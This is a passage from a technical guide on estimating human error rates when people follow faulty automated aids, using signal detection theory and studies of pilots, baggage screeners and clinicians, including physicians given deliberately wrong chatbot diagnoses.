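These intervals assume that every trial is independent. For the 96 errors in 200 weld inspections, the Jeffreys interval is 0.41 to 0.55, but only 20 people made those decisions, and an inspector who follows one wrong answer will probably follow others, as some of Skitka's students did. A common correction is

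effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of trials per person and *ρ* is the correlation between the same person's trials, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten trials per inspector and a *ρ* of 0.2, the 200 trials are worth 200 / 2.8, or about 71. The interval widens to between 0.37 and 0.59.

The correction can be large. The expert half of the colonoscopy data contains 5,040 choices by ten doctors. The AI was correct 79% of the time, so each doctor faced about 106 AI failures, which gives about 1,060 trials in total. Even if *ρ* were only 0.1, those trials would provide only as much information as about 92 independent trials.

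Each case, like each person, contributes several judgments. In one of the skin cancer data sets, 20 dermatologists judged the same 24 images with an AI that was right 83% of the time, so all the evidence about wrong advice comes from four images. One unusually deceptive image could change the result considerably. Papers seldom report *ρ*, but an analyst who has the raw data can avoid guessing it by repeatedly resampling people and cases, rather than individual judgments, and recalculating the error rate.

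### Differences between studies

Pooling studies narrows the interval, which can be misleading. Suppose five experiments with 200 independent trials each find error rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70. The pooled rate is 0.37, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.40. Only one of the five observed rates falls inside it. The interval is for the average rate across these experiments, but the analyst wants the rate in a workplace that nobody has studied.

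Treating the log-odds of the five rates as a sample from a normal distribution gives a 95% prediction interval of about 0.01 to 0.95 for the rate in a sixth study. The five rates are therefore of very little use in predicting the next one unless the analyst can explain why they differ.

Real error rates vary just as widely. Xing and colleagues cite maintenance work in German nuclear plants, where people erred once in 490 times when operating a circuit breaker and once in 7 when transporting fuel assemblies. Two other tasks from the same source had error rates of 1 in 33 and 1 in 36. The simple average of the four rates is 0.05, which is about 25 times the circuit breaker rate and about a third of the fuel transport rate. Berger and colleagues also found large differences between data sets in how readily people took advice and in how well they told good advice from bad, two behaviors that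 need separate measures.

It is usually better to base the estimate on the one or two studies that most resemble the workplace and use the others to set the range. A pooled mean is defensible only when the studies have similar tasks, participants and definitions of an error.

### Figures to reject

Some published figures cannot provide an HEP, however large the study, most often because the paper does not separately report people's errors on the cases where the aid failed. In the weld example, the inspectors' overall error fell from 26% to 19.6% after they saw the advice, but their error on the welds that the aid got wrong rose from 30% to 48%. A reader given only the totals of 196 final errors and 200 pieces of wrong advice could conclude only that *a* was at most 0.98.

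Using trials with correct advice as the baseline also causes a problem, because it makes the excess error rate look too large. The inspectors erred in 100 of those 800 trials, or 12.5%. Subtracting this from 48% gives an excess of 35.5 points, almost twice the true 18. The baseline is too low because correct advice prevents some of the errors that people would make alone. The welds that the aid judges correctly may also be easier.

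The analyst should also reject a figure if the participants had no real way to check the aid. In one of the data sets that Berger and colleagues used, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Working alone, they were right 51.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AI was right 87% of the time. People who accepted its wrong advice had almost nothing to check it against, so these cases are not commission errors.

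## Separating the user's ability from reliance on the aid

Someone who misses an event that the aid also missed may have been unable to see it, or may have seen something suspicious but decided it wasn't enough to act on because the aid gave no alert. The error rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to detect events from their caution about acting on them by counting false alarms as well as misses.

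### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an airport screener looks at each X-ray and forms an impression of how likely the bag is to contain a knife. Bags with knives look more suspicious on average, but a knife lying edge-on may look harmless, and an umbrella may look suspicious. A graph of these impressions would have two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless bags and one for bags with knives.

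The screener's sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The curves coincide at a d′ of 0, where the screener is guessing, and barely overlap at a d′ of 5.

The screener also has to decide how strong an impression justifies stopping the bag. This threshold is the criterion, or c, and its zero point is midway between the peaks. A screener with a positive criterion demands more evidence, which means fewer false alarms (harmless bags stopped) but also fewer hits (knives found). Both measures come from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

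d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.77) is about 0.74. A screener who finds 77% of knives and stops 23% of harmless bags has a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of 0. A colleague who finds 50% and stops 7% also has a d′ of about 1.5, but a criterion of about 0.74. The colleague misses more than twice as many knives, even though both screeners are about equally good at telling bags with knives from harmless ones.

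AI advice can shift the criterion without changing d′. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who saw AI recommendations, which were right 70% of the time, needed less evidence to report a theme than those working alone, but their d′ and overall accuracy were not significantly different. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′ and a similar criterion. Each person judged only 20 puzzles. The analysis also pooled "present" and "absent" recommendations, so it doesn't show how far each kind moved the criterion.

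### How an ideal user responds to silence

A sensible user should change the criterion after seeing the aid's output. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, explain by how much. Their rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an impression is if there is an event than if there isn't. The user should report an event when this ratio exceeds

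β = [P(no event) / P(event)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

where both probabilities take the aid's output into account. The matching criterion is c = ln β / d′.

When events and non-events are equally common and misses and false alarms are equally serious, the optimal β without an aid is 1 and the best criterion is 0. A user with a d′ of 1.5 who uses that criterion misses about 23% of events.

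If the user now has an aid that flags 95% of events and 5% of non-events, the cases it does not flag contain 19 non-events for every event, so β is 19. The best criterion is then 2.94 / 1.5 = 1.96 above the midpoint. The event curve peaks only 0.75 above the midpoint, so even an ideal user misses about 89% of the events that the aid missed. By symmetry, the same user acts on about 89% of false alerts.

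This is sensible because most silent cases contain no event. Of 1,000 silent cases, 50 contain an event. The ideal user misses 44 of these and raises 3 false alarms. A user who kept the unaided criterion would miss only 11 events but raise 215 false alarms.

| What the user does | Error when the aid is wrong | Error when the aid is right | Error overall | Combined d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 23% | 23% | 22.7% | 1.50 |
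| Tosses a coin after every disagreement | 61% | 11% | 13.8% | 2.18 |
| Always follows the aid | 100% | 0% | 5.0% | 3.29 |
| Shifts the criterion ideally | 89% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 3.34 |

A high conditional error rate is therefore not enough to show that users trust an aid irrationally, but it is still the correct input for the risk model. If the aid misses a knife, the probability that the screener also misses it is 0.89, whether or not the screener had good reasons to rely on the aid.

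The 89% also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss were 19 times as bad, the best criterion after silence would return to the midpoint, and the ideal user would miss 23% of those events. Misses are often far worse than false alarms in safety work, so an analyst who calls a user's behavior rational has to state how heavily each error was weighted.

The ideal user's miss rate also depends on ability. With a d′ of 3, and with misses and false alarms equally bad, the ideal user would miss only 30% of the events on which the aid was silent. Skitka's unaided students missed 3% of such events. If they raised false alarms equally rarely, their d′ was about 3.8. An ideal user with that d′ would miss about 14% after silence from the aid in the example, far fewer than the 41% that her aided students missed, which makes their result harder to justify as ideal use of the aid.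 The comparison is rough, partly because the ideal user can check every case without neglecting another task, while the students also had to attend to a joystick.

False alarms can help an analyst tell whether people looked at all. The ideal user in the example reports an event in only 0.3% of the silent cases that contain none. Someone who checked just one silent case in seven, using the unaided criterion, would also miss about 89% of events but would raise false alarms in about 3% of the silent cases without an event. The formula would then give a d′ of about 0.6 instead of 1.5. Telling this person to check more often could help, but the ideal user already checks every case.

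### How far people fall below the ideal

If the user and the aid have independent evidence and the user combines it perfectly, the best possible sensitivity is

d′ combined = √(d′user² + d′aid²)

In the example, that is √(1.5² + 3.29²) = 3.62. The person and the aid could reach this only if the aid showed how strong its evidence is. If the aid only raises a flag or stays silent, the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* give 3.34, barely above the aid's own 3.29. Meyer and Kuchar found that a person and an aid gain most from working together when their sensitivities are similar.

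*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people with this ideal. In three experiments, 108 participants judged whether random-dot pictures were mostly orange or mostly blue. The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time. A computer generated the aid's evidence separately from the dots, so the independence assumption held.

The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average, but their aided d′ was still 1.00 below the value given by the square-root formula and 0.69 below the best possible with a yes/no aid. It was also 0.29 below the d′ of the person or the aid alone, whichever was higher. Showing the strength of the aid's evidence didn't help, and neither did awarding points for correct answers.

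Participants moved their criterion in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. After a "no" from the aid, their criterion averaged 0.60, while the best value was 1.19. With a d′ of 2, roughly the average here, a person using a criterion of 0.60 would miss about 34% of the events that the aid missed. The same person would miss 58% with the best criterion, and 16% with a neutral criterion and no aid. People can therefore rely on an aid less than they should and still miss about twice as many events when it fails as they would without it.

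People used an aid even less efficiently in baggage screening. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) asked participants to look for knives in colored X-rays with a 93%-reliable aid. Of the strategies compared, their results came closest to the worst, deferring to the aid half the time. The timing of the aid's verdict, before or after the image, and the frequency of knives made little difference. In the worked example, tossing a coin after every disagreement gives a 61% error rate when the aid is wrong and leads the user to reject 11% of its correct verdicts.

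The shortfall also varies with the task. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, tested 127 people and found that they fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. Meyer and Kuchar describe the opposite problem, in which people kept responding to warnings unrelated to the system's state. An analyst therefore can't assume that users shift their criterion by a fixed fraction of the ideal amount.

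### Compliance and reliance

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, measure compliance (the response to flags) and reliance (the response to silence) as shifts from the user's unaided criterion:

Compliance = c without aid − c after a flag

Reliance = c after silence − c without aid

Zero means that the user ignores that output. The ideal user in the example has a value of 1.96 for each.

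In theory, compliance should depend only on how often flags are right (the positive predictive value) and reliance only on how often silence is right (the negative predictive value). *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) illustrates both with an aid that has 32 hits, 24 false alarms, 8 misses and 36 correct silences. Its flags are right in 32 of 56 cases, or 57%, and its silences in 36 of 44, or 82%.

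Researchers dispute whether people's reliance on an aid's silence is independent of their compliance with its alerts. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), students did a tracking task while monitoring a gauge with an aid's help. An aid that missed many failures reduced reliance but did not slow responses to its alerts. An aid with many false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. Students with this aid tracked worse even while it was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. They agreed with 35% of its false alerts, while students with the miss-prone aid agreed with only 5% of its wrong silences. These rates would be too low for most workplaces, since the students knew which kind of error to expect and encountered it in 32 of 80 trials.

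Wiczorek and colleagues found the same asymmetry with aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red or green cue. The accuracy of green cues had no significant effect on compliance. But when red cues were right only 75% of the time, the students showed no reliance on green cues, even though those were right 90% of the time. The journal version, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), calls reliance and compliance "separate, but related, forms of trust".

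However, in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) found no general asymmetry between the effects of false alarms and misses in a baggage task. Schuler found in his own experiments that people adapted to flags and silences independently. In his meta-analysis of earlier studies, the share of flags that people followed without checking rose by about 7 percentage points when flags were right 10 points more often. For silence, the rise was about 9 points. Those slopes relate each behavior only to its own predictive value, so they can't show whether false alarms also affect reliance.

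Still, the asymmetry is common enough to matter in a risk model. False alarms lead people to ignore true alerts, so an organization may have good reason to reduce false alarms. But if users then find the flags more believable, they may also rely more on the absence of a flag, and the omission rate could rise. The analyst should re-estimate both error rates after such a change.

Averages can also hide large differences between users. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang observed 41 students over 100 trials. The share of alerts the students followed without checking rose from 29% in the first quarter of the trials to 54% in the last. By then, 16 students followed more than 90% of alerts unchecked and 15 followed fewer than 10%, so an HEP based on the 54% average would describe very few of them.

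### Flags in the wrong place

A miscue is a flag on a harmless part of an image that contains a real target elsewhere. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied miscues using data from 99 professional airport screeners. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives while an aid drew red frames around possible explosives. One group saw wrong alarms only on harmless bags, a second saw them only on bags that contained a gun or knife elsewhere, and a third saw both kinds.

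Screeners who saw miscues missed about 8 percentage points more of the knives than screeners who did not. Only 16 of their 32 knife bags had a miscue, so if these bags account for the whole difference, the effect on them was about 16 points. The effect was smaller for guns, which are easier to see. Detection of bombs did not differ significantly between groups.

The screeners rejected most of the wrong alarms, but this low compliance did not protect them from missing threats. A screener could correctly decide that the red frame contained no bomb, then clear the bag and miss the knife. In that case, the aid's false alert contributed to an omission error. One explanation from Huegli and colleagues is that people stop searching after dealing with the frame. If so, the miscue reduces the evidence they gather rather than shifting their criterion.

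The study had no group without an aid, so it can't measure excess error over an unaided baseline. About 24% of the test bags contained a target, far more than at an airport, and Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm when targets are rarer. They recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second search.

### Limits of the method

Signal detection measures require repeated event and non-event trials for each output of the aid. An experiment in which the aid fails once per participant can estimate an HEP for the group, but not a d′ or criterion for each participant. A design with only one kind of failure has a similar problem. In the false-alarm condition of Dixon and colleagues, the aid never missed an event, so the hit rate can't be calculated for trials when the aid was silent.

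The standard formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites evidence against this for X-ray screening. A measure with a slope of 0.6, which corresponds to an event curve about 1.7 times as wide as the other, appears to be more valid than d′. With such curves, a stricter criterion can raise the calculated d′ even though the user is no better at the task. For example, if the peaks are 2 standard deviations of the narrower curve apart, moving the criterion from 1 to 2 of these standard deviations above the lower peak raises d′ from 1.6 to 2.0. Since users become stricter when the aid is silent, this increase could hide a real loss of sensitivity.

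Outside the laboratory, the user and the aid may also find the same cases hard, as Strigini and colleagues warned. If so, their errors are not independent and the square-root formula overestimates ideal performance. Even an ideal user may then miss more of the events that the aid missed than the worked example suggests.

Many tasks have more than two possible answers. A doctor choosing among twenty diagnoses, for example, has no single criterion for reporting an "event". Berger and colleagues avoid this problem by treating correct advice as the signal, so that accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. Their average acceptance rates of 34% for correct advice and about 20% for wrong advice would give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a criterion of 0.6, which means that people were reluctant to change their answers and poor at telling good advice from bad.

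This false-alarm rate is a switch rate, so before using it in a risk model, the analyst has to add the share of people who would have made the same mistake without the aid.

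## Error rates of pilots and drone operators

Flight simulators suit the study of automation bias because researchers can make an aid fail and know exactly when it failed. Some studies have tested airline pilots and others have tested students. An analyst usually needs both kinds, because the pilots are closer to the people in most aviation risk models, but the best student experiment exposed each person to more aid failures and included a group that worked without the aid.

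### The false engine-fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting system displayed a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), "virtually all" of the pilots shut down an engine anyway.

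In a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. Shutting down the engine on fairly weak evidence could be justified if ignoring a real fire is much worse than losing a healthy engine, but the pilots rejected that reasoning in their answers. If an analyst had asked these pilots what they would do and used the answers to estimate an HEP, the estimate would have been close to 0, while the observed rate was close to 1.

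Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who described their decisions afterward were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A pilot who falsely recalls several signs of fire will seem to have checked the warning and found support for it. Recordings of what the simulator displayed are therefore a much better basis for classifying errors than debriefings.

"Virtually all" is not a count, so it can't be used to calculate an interval. The study also has no unaided baseline, because every pilot had the alerting system. The nearest substitute is an earlier simulator experiment, also described by Aviation Today. In it, an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist. The excess error is 50 percentage points, and the share of would-be-correct decisions lost is 0.50 /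 (1 − 0.25) = 0.67. A paper checklist still gives pilots some help, so the 25% is not quite an unaided rate.

### Students with and without an aid

In the student experiment that Skitka published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999, the omission rate was 41%, compared with 3% without the automated aid, and the commission rate was 65%. Her report to NASA contains enough detail to calculate intervals for these rates.

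For commission errors, the report includes the percentage of students who made each number of errors. Converted to counts, the percentages match 39 students:

| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

The students made 153 errors in 234 opportunities, a rate of 0.65. The variance of their scores is about 2.97, which is 2.2 times the 1.36 or so expected if all the students had been equally likely to follow a wrong instruction. Setting 2.2 equal to 1 + (6 − 1) × *ρ* gives a correlation of about 0.24 between the same student's trials. The 234 trials then carry about as much information as 107 independent ones, which widens the 95% interval from 0.59–0.71 to 0.56–0.74.

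The omission rate is less certain. The aided students' average of 2.44 misses is consistent with 95 errors in 234 opportunities, a rate of 0.41. Skitka does not report misses for each student, but her significance test includes a variance of 2.28, averaged over the aided and unaided groups. The unaided students hardly ever erred, so nearly all of that variance must come from the aided group. The aided group's variance would then be about 4.4, three times what independent trials would produce, which gives an interval of about 0.30 to 0.52 for its error rate. The unaided students missed about 7 of 240 opportunities, which gives an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.06. Even if the aided rate were 0.30 and the unaided rate 0.06, the excess error would still be large, at about 0.24.

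The NASA report appears to contain two errors. Its discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events, which gives 59%. The lower figure matches the 41% error rate in Aviation Today's account of the published article. The degrees of freedom for the omission result imply 64 students, but the test statistic fits about 79.

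The time limit on its own explains very little of the omission rate. A gauge returned to its safe range after 10 seconds if nobody responded, but the unaided students had the same limit and missed almost nothing.

Skitka repeated the task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 working in pairs. On average, each person or pair missed 1.85 of 6 unannounced events and followed 3.25 of 6 wrong instructions, an omission rate of 0.31 and a commission rate of 0.54. These averages cover several kinds of training. Among those who received only the standard instructions, the commission rate was 0.64, almost the same as in the first experiment.

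The omission rate was less consistent, dropping from 0.41 to 0.31. Neither the training nor a second crew member had a significant effect on it, so they don't explain the drop. One possible reason is that the aid failed as many times in half as many flights, which may have kept the students more alert.

### Poor route suggestions

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how pilots change an aircraft's route around bad weather, a slower task than following a checklist or pressing a button. The 30 airline pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Ten drew their own routes on a map, and the computer only calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also request a route from the computer that stayed within chosen limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had the same tools and also received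 a suggested route automatically.

Every pilot worked through the same four cases, and in one of them the computer suggested a poor route. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested flying between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. A western route was clearly better, and all the pilots could view the current and forecast weather.

One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose the poor route, as did three of the ten who could ask for a suggestion and four of the ten who received one automatically. Only the automatic group provides an error rate conditional on seeing the wrong advice, because all ten pilots in it saw that advice. Pilots who had to ask got the poor route only if they specified no turbulence and no rain. If they allowed a little of each, the computer suggested the western route instead. Some of those ten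 may never have seen the poor suggestion, so 3 out of 10 is not the probability of following it.

The error rate is 0.40 for the automatic group, with an interval of 0.15 to 0.70, and 0.10 for the unaided baseline, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.38. The excess error is 0.30, but its interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.60. Four times as many pilots chose a dangerous route with automatic suggestions as without them, but the difference was only three pilots.

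Layton and colleagues do not think the pilots accepted the suggestion blindly. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who drew their own routes and three of those who could ask the computer for one. Several pilots in the automatic group rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence near its end, then chose the computer's route without examining its storms as closely. One said in the debriefing that he would have preferred the western route. These are still commission errors, but telling these pilots to consider alternatives would have achieved little because they had already done so.

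In another case, the computer suggested a reasonable route around a storm. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with access to suggestions chose it, compared with two of the ten who drew their own routes. Counting agreement across cases would combine this harmless agreement rate of 0.90 with the 0.40. The aid also prevented mistakes. When headwinds made a southern route slower, four of the ten unaided pilots chose it, compared with only one of the 20 with access to suggestions.

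*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* combines their results with the pilots' and concludes that the computer's role can strongly affect whether keeping a person "in the loop" works as a safeguard. It would make sense to add the dispatchers' counts for the San Antonio case to the rate, which is currently based on ten pilots.

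### Wrong advice about ice

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, gave some pilots an aid for flying in icy conditions. Ice can build up on the wings or the tail, and a pilot has to respond differently to each. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches to landing.

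Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) add in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* that the aid's information was right 70% of the time. The simulator moved and shook as an iced aircraft would, so the pilots had some physical evidence against wrong advice. They stalled on 30% of approaches without the aid, 18% when its information was accurate and 89% when it was inaccurate.

A pilot could follow wrong advice and avoid a stall, or reject it and stall anyway, so the stall rate doesn't measure how often pilots followed the advice. The figure of 0.89 is the relevant kind of number if the event-tree branch is "aircraft stalls after wrong icing advice", but for the branch "pilot follows wrong icing advice" the analyst needs the pilots' control inputs.

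The exact figure is 88.89%, which is 8 out of 9, though it could come from many more trials. With nine trials, the interval is 0.59 to 0.99. Without the raw counts, it is prudent to use this interval, which is wider than a larger sample would give.

These stall rates also allow a rough calculation of how reliable the aid has to be before it helps. At 70% reliability, the expected stall rate is

0.70 × 0.18 + 0.30 × 0.89 = 0.39

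which is worse than the 0.30 for pilots on their own. The two rates would be equal if the aid were right about 83% of the time. That assumes pilots would respond to a better aid in the same way. In practice they might follow it more readily, so its rarer mistakes could do more damage, and the true break-even point could be higher. Wrong information was also more costly from the command display than from the status display, which the 89% does not reveal.

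### Supervising drones

Recent drone experiments tend to measure trust and use of the aid more than errors after a specific failure. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. Participants complied with alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on the absence of alerts more often when it was prone to false alarms.

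Adjusting trust to the errors an aid usually makes is sensible, but it leaves people most exposed to the errors they least expect. Someone who has learned that an aid misses conflicts but rarely raises a false alarm will probably obey the occasional false alarm, while someone used to constant false alarms may take silence as a sign of safety. Analysts should therefore avoid applying a commission rate measured in an experiment with a miss-prone aid to an aid that often raises false alarms.

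The experiment also bears on the dispute over whether false alarms do more damage than misses. Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, possibly because people notice a false alarm more easily than a miss. When Jackson and colleagues made the two errors equally noticeable, trust fell by similar amounts, which is consistent with that explanation. But a comparison between two faulty aids can't show whether false alarms also reduced reliance below its level with a good aid. The results show only the direction of the differences, so they can guide an adjustment to an HEP but can't supply its starting value.

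People may also judge several aids together. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, asked participants to monitor two drones at once and varied the automation's reliability between 60% and 90%. A low-reliability drone made participants trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. In a risk model, adding an unreliable aid to a workstation could therefore raise override errors for a reliable aid, even if the reliable aid stays the same. Expertise may limit this effect. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes experienced fighter pilots who could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones.

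*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* (2025) comes closer to testing omission errors. Twenty students kept a crosshair on a target while automation handled warning lights, radio settings and fuel pumps. In nine of ten six-minute scenarios, one or more of these functions stopped working for one to three minutes. More frequent and more extensive failures generally raised workload and reduced trust and tracking accuracy, though not with every increase.

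Students had 10 seconds to respond to a warning light, so this set-up could easily yield an omission rate. But the analysis covered tracking, workload, trust and eye movements, and a fall in tracking accuracy can't replace a count of missed warnings. Students who expect a failure in almost every scenario are also a poor model for operators who haven't seen one in months.

### Accident and incident reports

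Automation-bias errors also happen outside simulators. In 2009, an altimeter failed on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. The pilots kept using the autopilot, and the aircraft crashed. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* attributes their late detection of the fault to their high trust in the automation. The accident is good evidence that a trained crew can make this error, and its details can help an analyst define the failure event. But one crash doesn't show how many other crews met a similar fault and dealt with it.

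An incident database has the same problem on a larger scale. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

Reports = opportunities × HEP × P(error gets reported)

Suppose an airline has 20 reports of pilots following wrong advice from an aid, and pilots report one such error in ten, so about 200 occurred. The HEP is about 0.5 if the aid gave wrong advice 400 times, but 0.01 if it did so 20,000 times. The analyst can't tell from the reports how often the aid was wrong, and usually doesn't know the reporting rate either.

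Percentages from such databases can be mistaken for error probabilities. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003), in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, examined a random sample of 1,299 reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System and found 75 that described memory failures by pilots. That is about 6% of the reports, but it doesn't measure how often pilots forget when they have something to remember. The percentage would fall if pilots began reporting more bird strikes, even if they forgot just as often.

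Omission errors are especially likely to go unreported, because a pilot who never notices an event has nothing to report unless it causes trouble later. Commission errors may also be missing from reports. If pilots remember confirming cues that were absent, as Mosier and colleagues found, they will describe the error as a reasonable response to several signs of danger.

Surveys don't solve the problem, because pilots have to estimate how often something happened that they didn't notice at the time. A survey published in AeroSafety World (2010) asked pilots at a US airline how often they fail to notice the autopilot's state after a distraction, with answers such as "between 31 and 45 percent of the time". In a typical case, the runway is changed late, and the pilots reprogram the flight computer but overlook a change in the descent mode.

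Direct observation is more useful because it gives a rate per flight. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, observers recorded 899 deviations from good practice on 60 flights, including 391 in monitoring, or 6.5 per flight. This rate still isn't an HEP, because there could be dozens or hundreds of things a crew should monitor on one flight, and most of the time no aid has failed.

On one observed flight, a first officer forgot to set the pressurization system, and the crew then missed the error during two checklists that both covered the same panel. A risk model that treated those checklists as independent recovery factors would have underestimated the probability of the crew missing the error.

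### Rates and their transfer to airline flying

The table lists the error rates for cases in which the aid has already failed. The intervals for the second student experiment come from its standard deviations.

| Study | Error | Rate | 95% interval | Rate without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues: pilots, false fire warning | Commission | Close to 1 | No count | No comparison group |
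| Checklist experiment in Aviation Today: pilots | Commission | 0.75 | No count | 0.25 with a paper checklist |
| Layton and colleagues: pilots, automatic suggestion | Commission | 0.40 | 0.15–0.70 | 0.10 |
| Sarter and Schroeder: pilots, wrong icing advice | Stall | 0.89 | 0.59–0.99, if from nine trials | 0.30 |
| Skitka, first experiment: students | Commission | 0.65 | 0.56–0.74 | Not applicable |
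| Skitka, first experiment: students | Omission | 0.41 | 0.30–0.52 | 0.03 |
| Skitka, second experiment: students | Commission | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | No comparison group |
| Skitka, second experiment: students | Omission | 0.31 | 0.25–0.37 | No comparison group |

The intervals for students are the narrowest, but these students had at most ten minutes of practice at a simple task. Every omission rate in the table comes from students. Airline pilots learn to scan their instruments routinely, so they may be better than students at catching an unannounced event, though their results with false warnings give little reason to expect this.

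The pilot experiments have very few failures per person. In the route-planning study, all ten pilots in the automatic group saw the same poor suggestion, so the interval of 0.15 to 0.70 covers differences between pilots but not between suggestions. All of them might have rejected a more obviously dangerous route. The false fire warning has the same limitation because it is a single type of alert, and it calls for urgent action. Its error rate near 1 would be a poor estimate for advice that a crew has twenty minutes to consider.

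Simulators may also make people more or less careful than they would be in real operations. Shutting down a healthy engine in a simulator endangers no passengers, so pilots may be less careful. But pilots go to simulators to practice emergencies, so they may be more alert than on an uneventful flight. The aids in these experiments also failed far more often than a certified aircraft system should, which gave people more reason to check them.

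The equipment is also old. The pilots in the route-planning study used a prototype after about an hour and a half of training, whereas an airline pilot may have used a similar aid for years. The fire-warning experiment copied a 1990s cockpit. A newer display might show the contradicting readings beside the warning, where they are harder to overlook, or on another page, where pilots would have to look for them.

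An airline could resolve much of this uncertainty by adding one false warning to its regular simulator training. If 300 pilots each received one warning, an observed error rate of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.56, and no correction for repeated trials by the same person would be needed. The main practical difficulty would be keeping the first pilots from telling the rest about the warning.

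## Error rates of clinicians given wrong or missing advice

In experiments with clinicians, error rates after wrong advice range from below 0.4 to about 0.9, almost as wide a range as for pilots. Several of these studies also measured how often clinicians err on the same cases without the aid. In some, the advice accounts for about half of the errors, while in others the clinicians would have made nearly all of the errors anyway.

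### Wrong diagnoses from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group of 22 got the recommendations unchanged, and the other 22 got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points, with an interval of 10.0 to 26.6.

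The 76.1% is an average over three flawed cases and three sound ones, but a risk model needs the error rate on the flawed cases alone. If the second group's accuracy on its sound cases equaled the first group's overall accuracy of 90.5%, its accuracy on the flawed cases was 2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7%, an error rate of 0.38. Even a direct count from 66 flawed cases would have an interval of about 0.27 to 0.50, and this indirect estimate is less certain.

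NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the wrong advice. If those who didn't consult it erred in 9.5% of cases, like the first group, those who did must have erred in about half of the cases with flawed advice. The error probability of 0.38 suits a workplace where consulting the aid is optional, and 0.5 is closer for one where every screen shows the recommendation. Neither figure can be used to calculate an excess error rate, because everyone in the trial had access to recommendations.

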